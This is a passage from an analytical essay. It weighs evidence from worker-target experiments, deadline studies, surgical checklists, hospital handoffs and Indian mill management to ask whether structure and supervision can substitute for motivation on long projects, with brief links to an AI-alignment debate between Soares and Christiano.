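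These effects are modest, since workers typed thousands of fields even on days without a target. They also didn't need to care what the records were for, because the firm had the data entered twice and quality-control staff checked the discrepancies. This is fairly good evidence that people can do steady, accurate work for months with inconsistent preferences and no interest in the project's goal. But each day's typing hardly depended on the previous day's, and typists faced few of the surprises that Soares has in mind when he argues that long projects require wants.

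### Deadlines that helped, and deadlines that didn't

Students with a task due in several weeks have more freedom to put it off. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance*, asked whether people will set themselves deadlines that carry penalties and whether these improve their work. In one experiment, participants had three weeks to find spelling and grammar errors in three computer-generated texts. They earned 10 cents for each error and lost $1 for each day a text was late. The experimenters gave one group evenly spaced deadlines, let another choose its own, and gave a third only the final deadline. Many people who could choose their deadlines set early ones, although this earned them nothing extra and risked penalties. Self-imposed deadlines helped somewhat, but the group with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

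Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated this experiment with 124 participants and found no statistically significant differences between the three groups in errors found, days late or earnings. About nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so, on average 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But many people never finished. Even in the group with evenly spaced deadlines, participants submitted only 52 percent of the texts, whereas the original paper implied that everyone had submitted everything. Hyndman and Bisin had obtained nearly identical results from 120 participants a year earlier. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original experiment, published the replication in 2026.

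Hyndman and Bisin could not get the original instructions for their replication, so they wrote new ones. They also moved the task onto a computer and doubled the payments. These changes applied to all three groups, so they would not obviously hide a benefit from deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin also found that the original study's payments didn't match its published payment rule and averages. Under that rule, many participants should have lost money. The replication data varied too much to rule out a small benefit from deadlines, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

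Two earlier experiments, which Hyndman and Bisin compare with their own, had cast doubt on whether deadlines help. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*, offered students $95 to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. More than 60 percent of those with only a final deadline completed the hours, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. A student who misses a weekly quota can't make up the hours later, as a student with only a final deadline can.

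In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2014) paid students for each task they finished and nothing for partial work. Many students set themselves binding deadlines, but those who did completed no more tasks than those who didn't. In the version published in 2020, Bisin and Hyndman reported that students did worse with deadlines. The students put off the work until a deadline was close and then found that they had misjudged how hard the task was.

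Targets helped the data-entry workers but deadlines did not help the students, and one difference is how well people could predict their own work. The data-entry workers tried the contracts during training, chose a new target each time they had the option, and missed only 2.6 percent of the targets they chose. When the experimenters imposed targets, workers typed more but missed 9 to 14 percent of them, so their earnings hardly rose. Workers also set lower targets at computers prone to network delays. A target or deadline seems to help when whoever sets it knows how long the work takes and what may interrupt it, which is harder to know at the start of a long project than at the start of a day's typing.

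### Habits and conscientiousness

Habits can also keep work going. A student who always studies after dinner doesn't have to decide each evening whether to begin, so present bias has less chance to interfere. In *More Than Resisting Temptation*, Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth (2015) proposed that people with good self-control make progress partly because good habits spare them from resisting temptation. They examined this idea in six studies with 2,274 participants.

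In one study, Galla and Duckworth followed teenagers who attended a five-day meditation retreat. Those who had reported better self-control beforehand had stronger meditation habits three months later, and those habits helped explain who met their practice goals. In another, study habits helped explain why students with better self-control completed more homework, earned better grades and were more likely to stay in college through the first year. The researchers did not assign habits at random, so something else, such as enjoying the subject, may have produced both the habit and the success.

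Habits, like routines in organizations, keep work going without a new decision each time. But a novelist who writes every morning will keep producing pages even after the plot stops making sense. She has to step back from the habit to notice the problem and decide what to change.

People also differ in how reliably they work under the same arrangements. Psychologists use the term conscientiousness for a lasting tendency to be organized, dependable and persistent. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991) combined 117 studies and found that conscientiousness predicted performance in every occupational group studied, including professionals, managers and skilled workers. The correlation was about 0.22 after statistical corrections. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) combined 92 meta-analyses covering 175 work-related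 variables. The average correlation was 0.20, and conscientiousness was associated in the desirable direction with 98 percent of the variables.

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people, which leaves plenty for causes other than disposition to explain. Disposition may also matter less when work is more structured. In *Autonomy as a Moderator of the Relationships Between the Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (1993), Barrick and Mount studied 146 managers and found that conscientiousness predicted performance better in jobs that gave them more freedom. We would expect this if rules and supervision partly substitute for a steady disposition. Conscientious people may also build better habits and seek out stricter arrangements, which would make the effects of disposition hard to separate from those of habits and structure.

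The data-entry experiment also offers some evidence of lasting differences, because workers' payday effects predicted which contracts they chose. But neither questionnaires about self-control nor choices between money now and money later predicted the payday effects. Kaur and colleagues suggest that self-control may depend on the setting, so predicting it at work would require measuring it there.

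Even a myopic employee needs less direction from a manager if she is conscientious, because she returns to unfinished tasks after interruptions without being told. She need not value the outcome, and if her manager gives her a different task, she will usually pursue it just as steadily. Paul Christiano drew the same distinction for AI when he asked whether a system would keep pursuing X after someone asked it for Y.

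### The extended will

The philosophers Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argue in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2010) that a person's will is partly located in her surroundings. They build on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument about memory. If a forgetful man always carries a notebook and trusts what he has written in it, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. So Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude it from his mind just because it is outside his head.

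Heath and Anderson apply similar reasoning to self-control and argue that people rarely get through unpleasant work by willpower alone. A student may go to a library where there is little else to do, or promise a draft to a friend. She also relies on term dates and opening hours, which she didn't arrange. Heath and Anderson suggest that experiments on irrational choice may therefore show more about what happens when an experimenter removes these supports than about how well people manage in ordinary life.

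There is some historical evidence that people may want outside discipline. Before the Industrial Revolution, many self-employed textile workers took Monday off and worked long hours toward the end of the week. Factories then imposed fixed hours even on workers they paid by the piece. Kaur and colleagues cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that 29 of 32 linen mills in Belfast in the 1890s fined workers for minor lateness. Twenty-one locked out pieceworkers who were a few minutes late, even though this meant losing their output for the day. Clark suggests that workers valued these constraints because they helped with self-control, while other historians think capitalists forced them on workers. In Mysore, about 70 percent of the workers surveyed agreed that rules against absence would help them come to work more often, but 24 percent disagreed.

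Surroundings can matter this much without being part of a person's will. An alarm clock gets a man out of bed, but we would normally call it a cause of his getting up, not part of his will. For a project's reliability, this distinction matters less than who controls the outside support and whether it works. A typist who leaves the firm loses its fixed hours and weekly payday, and may work less steadily without them. The deadline experiments also show that some outside supports don't make up for weak resolve.

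### What choosing a commitment reveals

A worker who sets a target in the morning apparently expects to want something different in the afternoon. This looks like evidence of inconsistency, but she may also have a higher-level preference for doing a full day's work and be using the target to control her wish to stop early. In that case she has conflicting wants but gives one authority over the other.

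The Mysore results give this interpretation some support. As workers gained experience, those who benefited most from targets remained more likely to choose them, while the others chose them less often. Workers generally set targets that raised their earnings. Yet any higher-level preference they had guided their choices only some of the time. Even the workers with the largest payday effects chose a target on fewer than half of the days when they could, partly because workers at computers with unreliable connections were wary of committing themselves the evening before. Those payday effects did not shrink with experience.

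People choose a commitment based on how they expect to behave later, and they may be wrong, so the choice doesn't prove that they have present bias. Bisin and Hyndman estimated that about 30 percent of their students were likely to have it. When these students had a single task, their estimated β was only 0.23. When Bisin and Hyndman counted attempts as well as completed tasks, β rose to 0.62, which suggests that some apparent procrastinators had tried and failed because they were overconfident. Among students with several similar tasks, they estimated no present bias at all, but many of these students still set themselves binding deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that these students underestimated their own self-control.

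A typist who sets a target wants something in Soares's behaviorist sense, since she steers back toward a day's earnings despite an obstacle she will create herself. But her goal is her wages, and her effort produces accurate records because of the contract.

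## Hospital teams: checklists and handoffs between shifts

A patient's stay in hospital outlasts any one shift, so staff take over treatment that other people began, and each sees only part of it. An early error can spoil good work done days later. Researchers have studied two kinds of structure that hospitals use against such errors: surgical checklists and handoff programmes. A surgical checklist covers a few hours, from just before the anaesthetic until the patient leaves the operating room. Studies of checklists can show whether checks stop people from skipping steps they already know about. A handoff programme covers a stay of several days, so studies of these programmes can show whether a plan survives repeated changes of staff. Neither kind of study can show directly what happens over a year or more, when the plan itself may turn out to be wrong.

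### How errors add up

Suppose a treatment has 100 steps, each step has a 98 percent chance of going right, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps go right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If someone checks every step and repairs 90 percent of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. A second, independent check that repairs 90 percent of the remaining errors lowers the error rate to 0.02 percent and raises the chance of success to about 98 percent.

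| Steps | No check | One check | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 14% | 82% |

Each added check therefore allows a project ten times as long with about the same reliability, but only if the checks fail independently. Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, and two nurses each compare the drug's label with the prescription. Both nurses will approve the drug, however careful they are. If the second check always misses the same errors as the first, the chance of completing 100 steps stays at 82 percent. If it catches half of what the first one missed, the chance is 90 percent. Copies of one AI model that check one another may also miss the same errors.

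The precedent for this reasoning is a set of lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956. John von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. (He had earlier helped to write the axioms that define coherent preferences.) One of his examples is a component that stores a single yes or no by sending a signal round a loop. If each pass reverses the answer with probability ε, the chance that an answer is still right after s passes is

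½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

With an error rate of 2 percent per pass, the chance that the information is still correct after 100 passes is 51 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Gács (1986), who continued this line of research, concluded more generally that stored information decays and that a computer must actively maintain it.

Von Neumann's simplest remedy was to run three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the component that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the new error rate is

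η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that two or three of the copies are wrong. If the copies err 10 percent of the time and the vote counter 1 percent, the combined system errs 3.7 percent of the time. Further rounds of voting bring the rate down to about 1 percent but no lower, because the last vote counter can also fail. If the vote counters fail one time in six or more, repeated voting can't keep the system's error rate from moving toward 50 percent.

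This kind of reliability can require a great deal of hardware. Von Neumann estimated that tripling the machinery at every stage of a calculation 160 steps deep would take more components than there are electrons in the universe. He also worked out a design that needs fewer components, in which each signal travels along a bundle of parallel lines. Some components do the calculation, and others only bring the lines in a bundle back into agreement. Even with this design, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 lines per bundle to run for eight hours between errors.

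These components have no preferences, so a system can be reliable without parts that care about the result. But voting corrects only random failures. Three copies of a machine wired for the wrong calculation will all give the same wrong answer. Von Neumann also called his assumption of independent errors unrealistic. He warned that a machine whose signals return to the same component could preserve a mistake instead of correcting it, and he proposed shuffling the lines to prevent this.

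### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The operating team goes through it aloud at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the steps that could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

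The researchers compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. Each hospital had a local investigator who led the project, a full-time data collector, and support from its administration. Staff learned to use the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the principal investigators visited every site. The rate of major complications, including death, fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

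Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety measures, such as checking the patient's airway and giving antibiotics on time. Staff carried out all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent with it. Omissions were common in both periods, but most patients had no major complication. In the arithmetic above, every uncorrected error spoils the result, whereas in surgery many omissions do no harm. The omissions were also far from independent. If they had been spread evenly across hospitals, the rates for the individual measures imply that only about one patient in six would have received all six before the checklist. Twice as many did, because one hospital already carried out all six for 94 percent of its patients, while four others did so for less than 4 percent.

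The results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in different ways, if it worked at all. In one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 percent and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as we would expect if the checklist prevented infections by reminding staff to give the drug. But in the hospital that began with the best record, staff carried out all six measured steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after, so those steps can't explain why complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better communication might explain it, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but so might the researchers' attention or chance.

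### Mandatory checklists in Ontario

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist after these results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after. The first period included 109,341 operations and the second 106,370.

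After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days was 0.71 percent before hospitals introduced the checklist and 0.65 percent after. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

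The checklist may still have had a modest benefit, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. But these results rule out an effect as large as the one in earlier research, at least for Ontario as a whole. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies in which the risk of death fell by 43 percent.

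In a Longwoods commentary, people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada criticized the study's method and conclusions and feared that publishing it would do patients a disservice. They knew how hospitals had adopted the checklist, but they also had a stake in its success.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the patients explain part of the conflict. In Ontario, 61 percent of the operations were day surgery and about a fifth were on the eye, whereas only about a tenth of the patients in the eight-city study went home the same day. Fewer patients in Ontario were therefore likely to die whatever the staff did. In the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. But the differences between patients don't explain all of the conflict. Among Ontario patients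 who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent. And in the same four hospitals of the eight-city study, complications fell significantly, from 10.3 to 7.1 percent.

Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes during the same months may have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem. They did not randomly assign operating rooms to use the checklist, because staff in the other rooms would have picked up the same practices. Urbach and colleagues replied that researchers could randomize whole hospitals, and noted in 2014 that no randomized trial had yet shown the checklist to be effective. They also suspected that hospitals with good results were more likely to publish them. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 review of the meta-analyses on the WHO checklist, found that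 they agree on lower rates of complications and death, but rated confidence in their results as critically low.

People may also work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In the eight-city study, the fall in complications did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room. But the staff had all learned the checklist as part of a research project, with their hospital management's support. Urbach and colleagues used routine records, so Ontario's surgical teams had no researchers watching them.

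If weak study designs explain the large gains, the eight-city study provides little evidence about structure, and none about whether structure can replace motivation. If the Hawthorne effect explains them, the study does provide evidence for a different type of structure, because observation is a form of supervision. Even surgical teams, who have strong reasons to want their patients to live, would do better work when someone watches them. To keep the gains, a hospital would need someone to continue watching after the researchers left.

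### Ticking the boxes

Another explanation is that many of Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in 92 percent of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98 percent afterward. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed it. The ministry published the figures, so hospitals had a reason to report high numbers whether or not their teams had paused and talked. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* recounts that Leape, a researcher at the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study.

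Other evidence also gives reason for doubt. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77 percent lower for patients whose teams completed all of it, no lower for those whose teams completed only part of it, and 57 percent higher for those whose teams completed none of it.

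The Dutch figures probably exaggerate the checklist's effect, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge. A team rushing to save someone with a ruptured artery may have no time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. A careful team may complete the checklist and also do everything else well. But the figures do show that requiring a checklist doesn't ensure that people complete it.

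Box-ticking is an extreme case of a check failing along with the step it is meant to protect. A tired team may forget the antibiotic and still tick the box for it. If the team ticks the box every time it forgets a step, the check catches no errors, and the chance of completing all 100 steps is 13 percent, the same as with no check. The records will show full compliance, so managers have no reason to investigate.

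If box-ticking explains Ontario's result, a checklist alone can't replace motivation, because it works only if someone has a reason to carry it out properly. That reason doesn't have to be concern for the patient. At the data-entry firm in Mysore, a typist gained little by pretending to be accurate, because the firm compared two typed copies of each record. A hospital could similarly ask an outsider to watch a random sample of operations. But someone would have to make sure the outsider did the job, and it is easier for an outsider to observe whether the team talked than whether it listened.

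### Crises in a simulated operating room

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested checklists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Large hospitals see such crises often, but an individual doctor or nurse may see few of them and so get little practice. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals managed a series of crises in a simulated operating room. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of the scenarios and worked from memory in the rest.

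HealthDay reports that teams missed 23 percent of the recommended life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6 percent when they had checklists. Every team did better with checklists, and 97 percent of participants said they would want the team to use one if they were the patient in such a crisis. If a crisis required ten of these steps and the misses were independent, a team would complete all ten 7 percent of the time from memory and 54 percent with a checklist.

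This is the best evidence in surgery that a checklist itself can improve work. The same people managed simulated crises with and without checklists, and knew researchers were watching both times, so neither their general commitment nor a Hawthorne effect can easily explain the difference. They presumably wanted to save the patient each time but could not remember everything under pressure.

The experiment measured how many steps the teams took, not whether real patients survived. *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports the researchers' caveat that adherence might not improve as much in a real operating room. Teams in a simulation also know that a crisis is coming. In practice, somebody has to notice that a patient is in danger, work out which emergency it is and find the right checklist.

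Nate Soares's argument depends on surprises that nobody listed in advance. A massive haemorrhage surprises the team in the room, but the people who wrote the checklist expected that some patient would have one. The experiment therefore shows that a checklist can help with rare problems that experts have anticipated, but it doesn't test problems that nobody has seen before.

### Handing patients from one shift to the next

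In a hospital handoff, a doctor ending a shift passes patients to a colleague. An average stay of five days, with two handoffs a day, involves about ten. If an important fact has a 95 percent chance of getting through each handoff, and is not passed on any other way, it gets through all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per handoff, it gets through all ten about 90 percent of the time.

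Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied an attempt to improve these transfers on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, learned to cover five points both aloud and in writing. The initials spell I-PASS, the programme's name:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
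- Patient summary: why the patient came to hospital, what has happened since, and the current plan.
- Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

Besides a form, the programme included a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session for residents. Senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters and a logo to keep the programme going. The researchers measured errors for six months before the programme, took six months to introduce it, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as before. A nurse at each hospital searched patients' records and staff reports for possible errors.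 Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed only about 70 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries due to errors fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Injuries that no one could have prevented hardly changed, as we would expect if the improvement came from better handoffs rather than from treating healthier children. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

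The study had no control group, however, and results varied between hospitals. Handoffs improved at all nine, but error rates fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 errors per 100 admissions, which could have been chance. Nearly two-thirds of the total reduction in errors came from the two hospitals with the highest rates at the start. The combined rate at the other seven fell by about 13 percent. Hospitals with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next even if nothing changes, so the overall 23 percent reduction may overstate what a typical hospital would gain.

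The programme reduced errors in diagnosis from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, the most common type, did not fall significantly. Better handoffs can help when a doctor lacks information about the patient, but they do less to prevent a doctor who knows the right dose from typing the wrong one, which calls for a check on the prescription itself.

In I-PASS, the incoming doctor repeats the main points, and the two doctors compare them with what the outgoing doctor said while both are present, so errors aren't passed on unnoticed as they are in von Neumann's memory loop. I-PASS also includes written notes, which preserve facts that someone forgets to mention but can also preserve mistakes.

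Soares argues that nobody could write down a plan with a branch for every surprise, but the contingency plans of a doctor who is going home need to cover only the next shift. The colleague who takes over sees what has happened, changes the plan if necessary and writes the next set of contingencies, so nobody has to foresee the whole stay. A harness does much the same when it passes notes from one session of an AI model to the next. But each doctor still has to understand what the treatment is for, or the revised plans could drift away from that purpose.

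### Commitment to patients

Staff commitment may explain why the programmes had different results. The local investigators in the eight-city study chose to lead the project, whereas Ontario's hospitals were under pressure from a ministry. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by an American government agency, attributes the success of I-PASS to the residents' very high engagement. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a similar debate over whether the WHO checklist's gains came from the list itself or from an accompanying change in culture.

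Urbach and colleagues tried to test for enthusiasm by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that waited. They found no meaningful difference in its effect. This counts a little against the explanation, but the adoption date is a poor measure of enthusiasm. An eager manager may have adopted the checklist early while the surgeons thought it a waste of time.

If commitment explains the difference, structure and motivation work together in hospitals, and adding a checklist would do little for a team that didn't care about patients. But supervision could explain the same pattern. The I-PASS hospitals had senior doctors who observed handoffs, and the eight-city hospitals had data collectors. Ontario required neither observers nor formal team training. None of these studies separated the effect of caring about patients from the effect of having someone check the work.

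These studies do show that commitment alone is not enough. Before the checklist was introduced, only 56 percent of patients in the eight cities received appropriate antibiotics on time, although the staff presumably wanted to prevent infections. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the drug, because patients who received it on the ward often faced delays afterward. Caring more about infections would not have shortened those delays. Teams in the simulated crises also forgot almost a quarter of the steps when they had no checklist.

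Improvements of this kind can outlast the initial enthusiasm. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes results from Peter Pronovost's programme to prevent catheter infections in intensive care. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 at 16 to 18 months after the programme began. This shows that a hospital can maintain a routine for more than a year, although each patient's treatment is far shorter.

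To test whether structure can replace motivation, researchers would need to compare committed and indifferent staff who follow the same procedures, but no hospital would deliberately recruit indifferent staff. The study of typists in Mysore comes closer to that test, but their work had few surprises. In hospitals, the people who deal with surprises already want the patient to recover. A senior doctor can abandon the planned treatment when it stops working, and patients or their parents can complain if nobody does. The checklists and handoff forms helped these people remember and communicate, but the studies did not test how the procedures would work without people who could tell that the plan had failed.

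## Indian textile mills: supervision and management practices

A randomized trial in Indian weaving mills separates supervision from motivation better than the hospital studies do. The trial changed how managers monitored production but left the owners' profit motive unchanged, and it did not lead the firms to buy equipment or hire workers.

### The trial

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, studied 17 family-owned firms that weave cotton cloth in western India. The firms had about 270 employees on average and 28 plants between them. The researchers hired an international consulting company to improve management at 14 randomly chosen plants and used 6 plants in other firms as controls. At the remaining 8 plants, they only recorded which management practices were in use and how the plant was organized.

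The consultants spent a month assessing each treatment and control plant and setting up measures of output, quality, stocks and energy use. They then spent four months helping the treatment plants adopt as many of 38 practices as their managers would accept. Managers were to log defects by type and analyse them daily, meet every day to review production and quality, service the looms on a schedule, and compare yarn stocks with a set level. Other practices covered job descriptions, bonuses and delivery deadlines. After the assessment, the control plants received only data-collection visits and some light advice.

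The share of the practices in use rose from 26 to 63 percent at treatment plants and by about 12 percentage points at control plants. In their 2011 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the consulting reduced defects by 32 percent and yarn stocks by 16 percent, and raised output by 5 to 6 percent and productivity by 11 percent. In the 2013 article of the same title, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues estimated a productivity gain of 17 percent in the first year.

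The productivity figure is a calculation, because the owners would not show their internal accounts. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the value a plant adds is

Y = AL^αK^(1−α)

where L is hours of work, K is capital, A is productivity, and 1 − α is capital's share, which they set at 0.42. Yarn made up 8 percent of the plants' capital, so cutting yarn stocks by 16.4 percent reduced K by about 1.3 percent. Producing the same value with that much less capital implies a rise in A of about 0.42 × 1.3, or a little over half a percent. Larger contributions came from higher output and from less time spent mending cloth.

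Because twenty plants is a small sample, the researchers checked whether chance could have produced the result by recalculating the effect for all 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treatment firms out of 17. Fewer than 2 percent of these gave a difference in defects as large as the real one. The fall in yarn stocks did not pass this test. Quality and output improved in every treatment plant, so no single plant accounts for the gains.

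The consultants also measured the results of their own advice. To guard against bias, a member of the research team visited about every two months to review the data with the owners and tour the factories. A Hawthorne effect is less of a worry here than in the operating rooms, because consultants also visited and measured the control plants, and nobody told those plants they were controls. But treatment plants got much more attention, with an average of 733 hours of consultants' time compared with 225 for control plants.

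### Measuring, comparing and correcting

Supervising a mill means measuring the cloth, comparing the result with a standard, and correcting the cause of any difference. Before the trial, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a set procedure for analysing the records and acting on them.

The consultants combined the main types of defect, weighted by severity, into one daily score. If a loom developed a fault, the score showed it that day and managers dealt with it at the next day's meeting. Before that, such faults often lasted for weeks because the workers who inspected and mended the cloth had no way to get the loom repaired and no reason to try.

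Suppose a worn part makes a loom leave ten flaws a day. After three weeks there are 210 flaws to mend, but only 20 if a mechanic replaces the part after two days. The early repair cuts the damage by more than 90%, even though the part wears out as often as before and the weaver is no more careful. The check shortens how long each error lasts, whereas in the earlier hospital example it reduced the number of uncorrected errors.

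Managers could also use months of records to find out which yarns, looms, weavers and designs produced the most defects. If a design with complex stitching kept producing defects, the firm could drop it from the catalogue. A weaver could not have made that correction, because it depends on what the firm can sell at a profit.

None of this required the weavers to care more about cloth or to want different things outside work. But the researchers did not measure workers' attitudes, and the practices included bonuses, which Bloom and colleagues think helped to raise output. Bonuses change incentives, so the trial doesn't show that supervision alone produced every gain. The timing suggests that supervision produced much of the fall in defects. Defects began to drop quickly from about the fifth week, when the help with new practices started, and firms usually tried the changes to quality and stock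 control before the harder ones to personnel management.

### Why workers accept direction

Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how organizations make decisions, offered an explanation of where such work gets its direction. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) distinguished a sales contract, in which the buyer pays for a specified service, from an employment contract, in which the worker takes a wage and agrees to do whatever the employer asks within certain limits. He modelled when it is rational to choose employment and where the limits should lie.

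A hypothetical mill owner will need a man tomorrow either to mend cloth or to sort yarn, and the two are equally likely. The job that turns out to be needed is worth 1,000 rupees to the owner, and the other is worth 400. If they settle on mending today, the owner can expect 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 400 = 700 rupees. If he decides tomorrow, he gets 1,000. The man hardly minds which job he does, so he agrees to let the owner choose tomorrow for an extra 50 rupees, which leaves the owner 250 better off. If the alternative to mending were dangerous, the man might demand an extra 400 rupees. That is more than the 300 rupees the owner gains from waiting, so they would leave the dangerous job out of the agreement.

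This arrangement deals with part of the problem Nate Soares raised about plans too large to write down. The owner and the worker don't have to list every event and the right response to it, because they have agreed on who will choose the response. Like the language model in Paul Christiano's reply to Soares, the worker can change tasks without defending the goal of the previous one. He will sort yarn today and mend cloth tomorrow. He must want the wage, or at least want to keep the job, but the employer chooses his tasks.

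### Rewarding what the firm can measure

A worker can accept an order to watch for flaws and still watch carelessly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. In a version with two tasks, the worker's pay is

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are imperfect measurements of effort on the two tasks, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each. Suppose that an hour of attention costs the worker the same on either task, and adds the same amount to that task's measurement. He will then spend his time on the task with the higher rate.

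If task 1 is weaving more metres of cloth and task 2 is avoiding flaws, an employer who can't measure flaws has to set α₂, the pay rate for quality, at zero. Any positive rate for metres then draws the worker's attention away from flaws. If inspectors catch the flaws, he may neglect the loom instead. Paying for a bad measure of quality makes his income depend partly on luck, and if the measurement error has variance σ², a worker with risk aversion r needs about ½rα₂²σ² in compensation for that risk. So the harder quality is to measure, the weaker the best incentive for quantity. In some cases, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage even though she can measure quantity well.

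This may explain why a newspaper pays freelance writers by the word but staff reporters a salary. It also helps explain why the data-entry firm in Mysore, which could check accuracy, could safely pay a piece rate.

Employers can also redesign jobs instead of changing pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best by making one person responsible for each task and putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A mill could pay weavers by output and employ mechanics on a fixed wage to maintain the looms. Managers can also replace incentives with rules. If they shut down each loom for servicing on a set day, they don't need to pay workers a bonus to remember it.

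All these arrangements depend on someone caring about more than the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. A weaver who wanted only his bonus would have no reason to report that the daily defect score missed a flaw that customers hated. Someone who wants satisfied customers, or the profit they bring, has to notice the omission and revise the score.

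### Owners who wanted profit and missed it

The managing director of every mill firm was its largest shareholder, and only family members held real power over finance, purchasing, operations or hiring. Yet these owners, many of whose firms had been in business for 20 years or more, had not adopted practices that Bloom and colleagues estimated would add about $228,000 a year to profit. Apart from the consultants' fees, the changes cost less than $3,000 per firm.

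The consultants recorded why each plant had not adopted each practice. About 15 percent of the initial gaps arose because the firm had never heard of the practice, and slightly more than 45 percent because it had mistaken beliefs about whether the practice would be profitable. Owners often said that their quality was too good to need recording. They were comparing their cloth with that of nearby mills, and although they may have been right by that standard, they were wrong by international ones.

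Most of these failures came from wrong beliefs, so they are poor evidence that the owners had inconsistent preferences. Their procrastination is better evidence. Even once convinced, owners often took months to act. They already worked 68 hours a week on average, which explains some of the delay, but the consultants also saw them put off decisions they could have made quickly. Whatever the causes, the owners' steady wish for profit had not been enough to steer the mills toward it.

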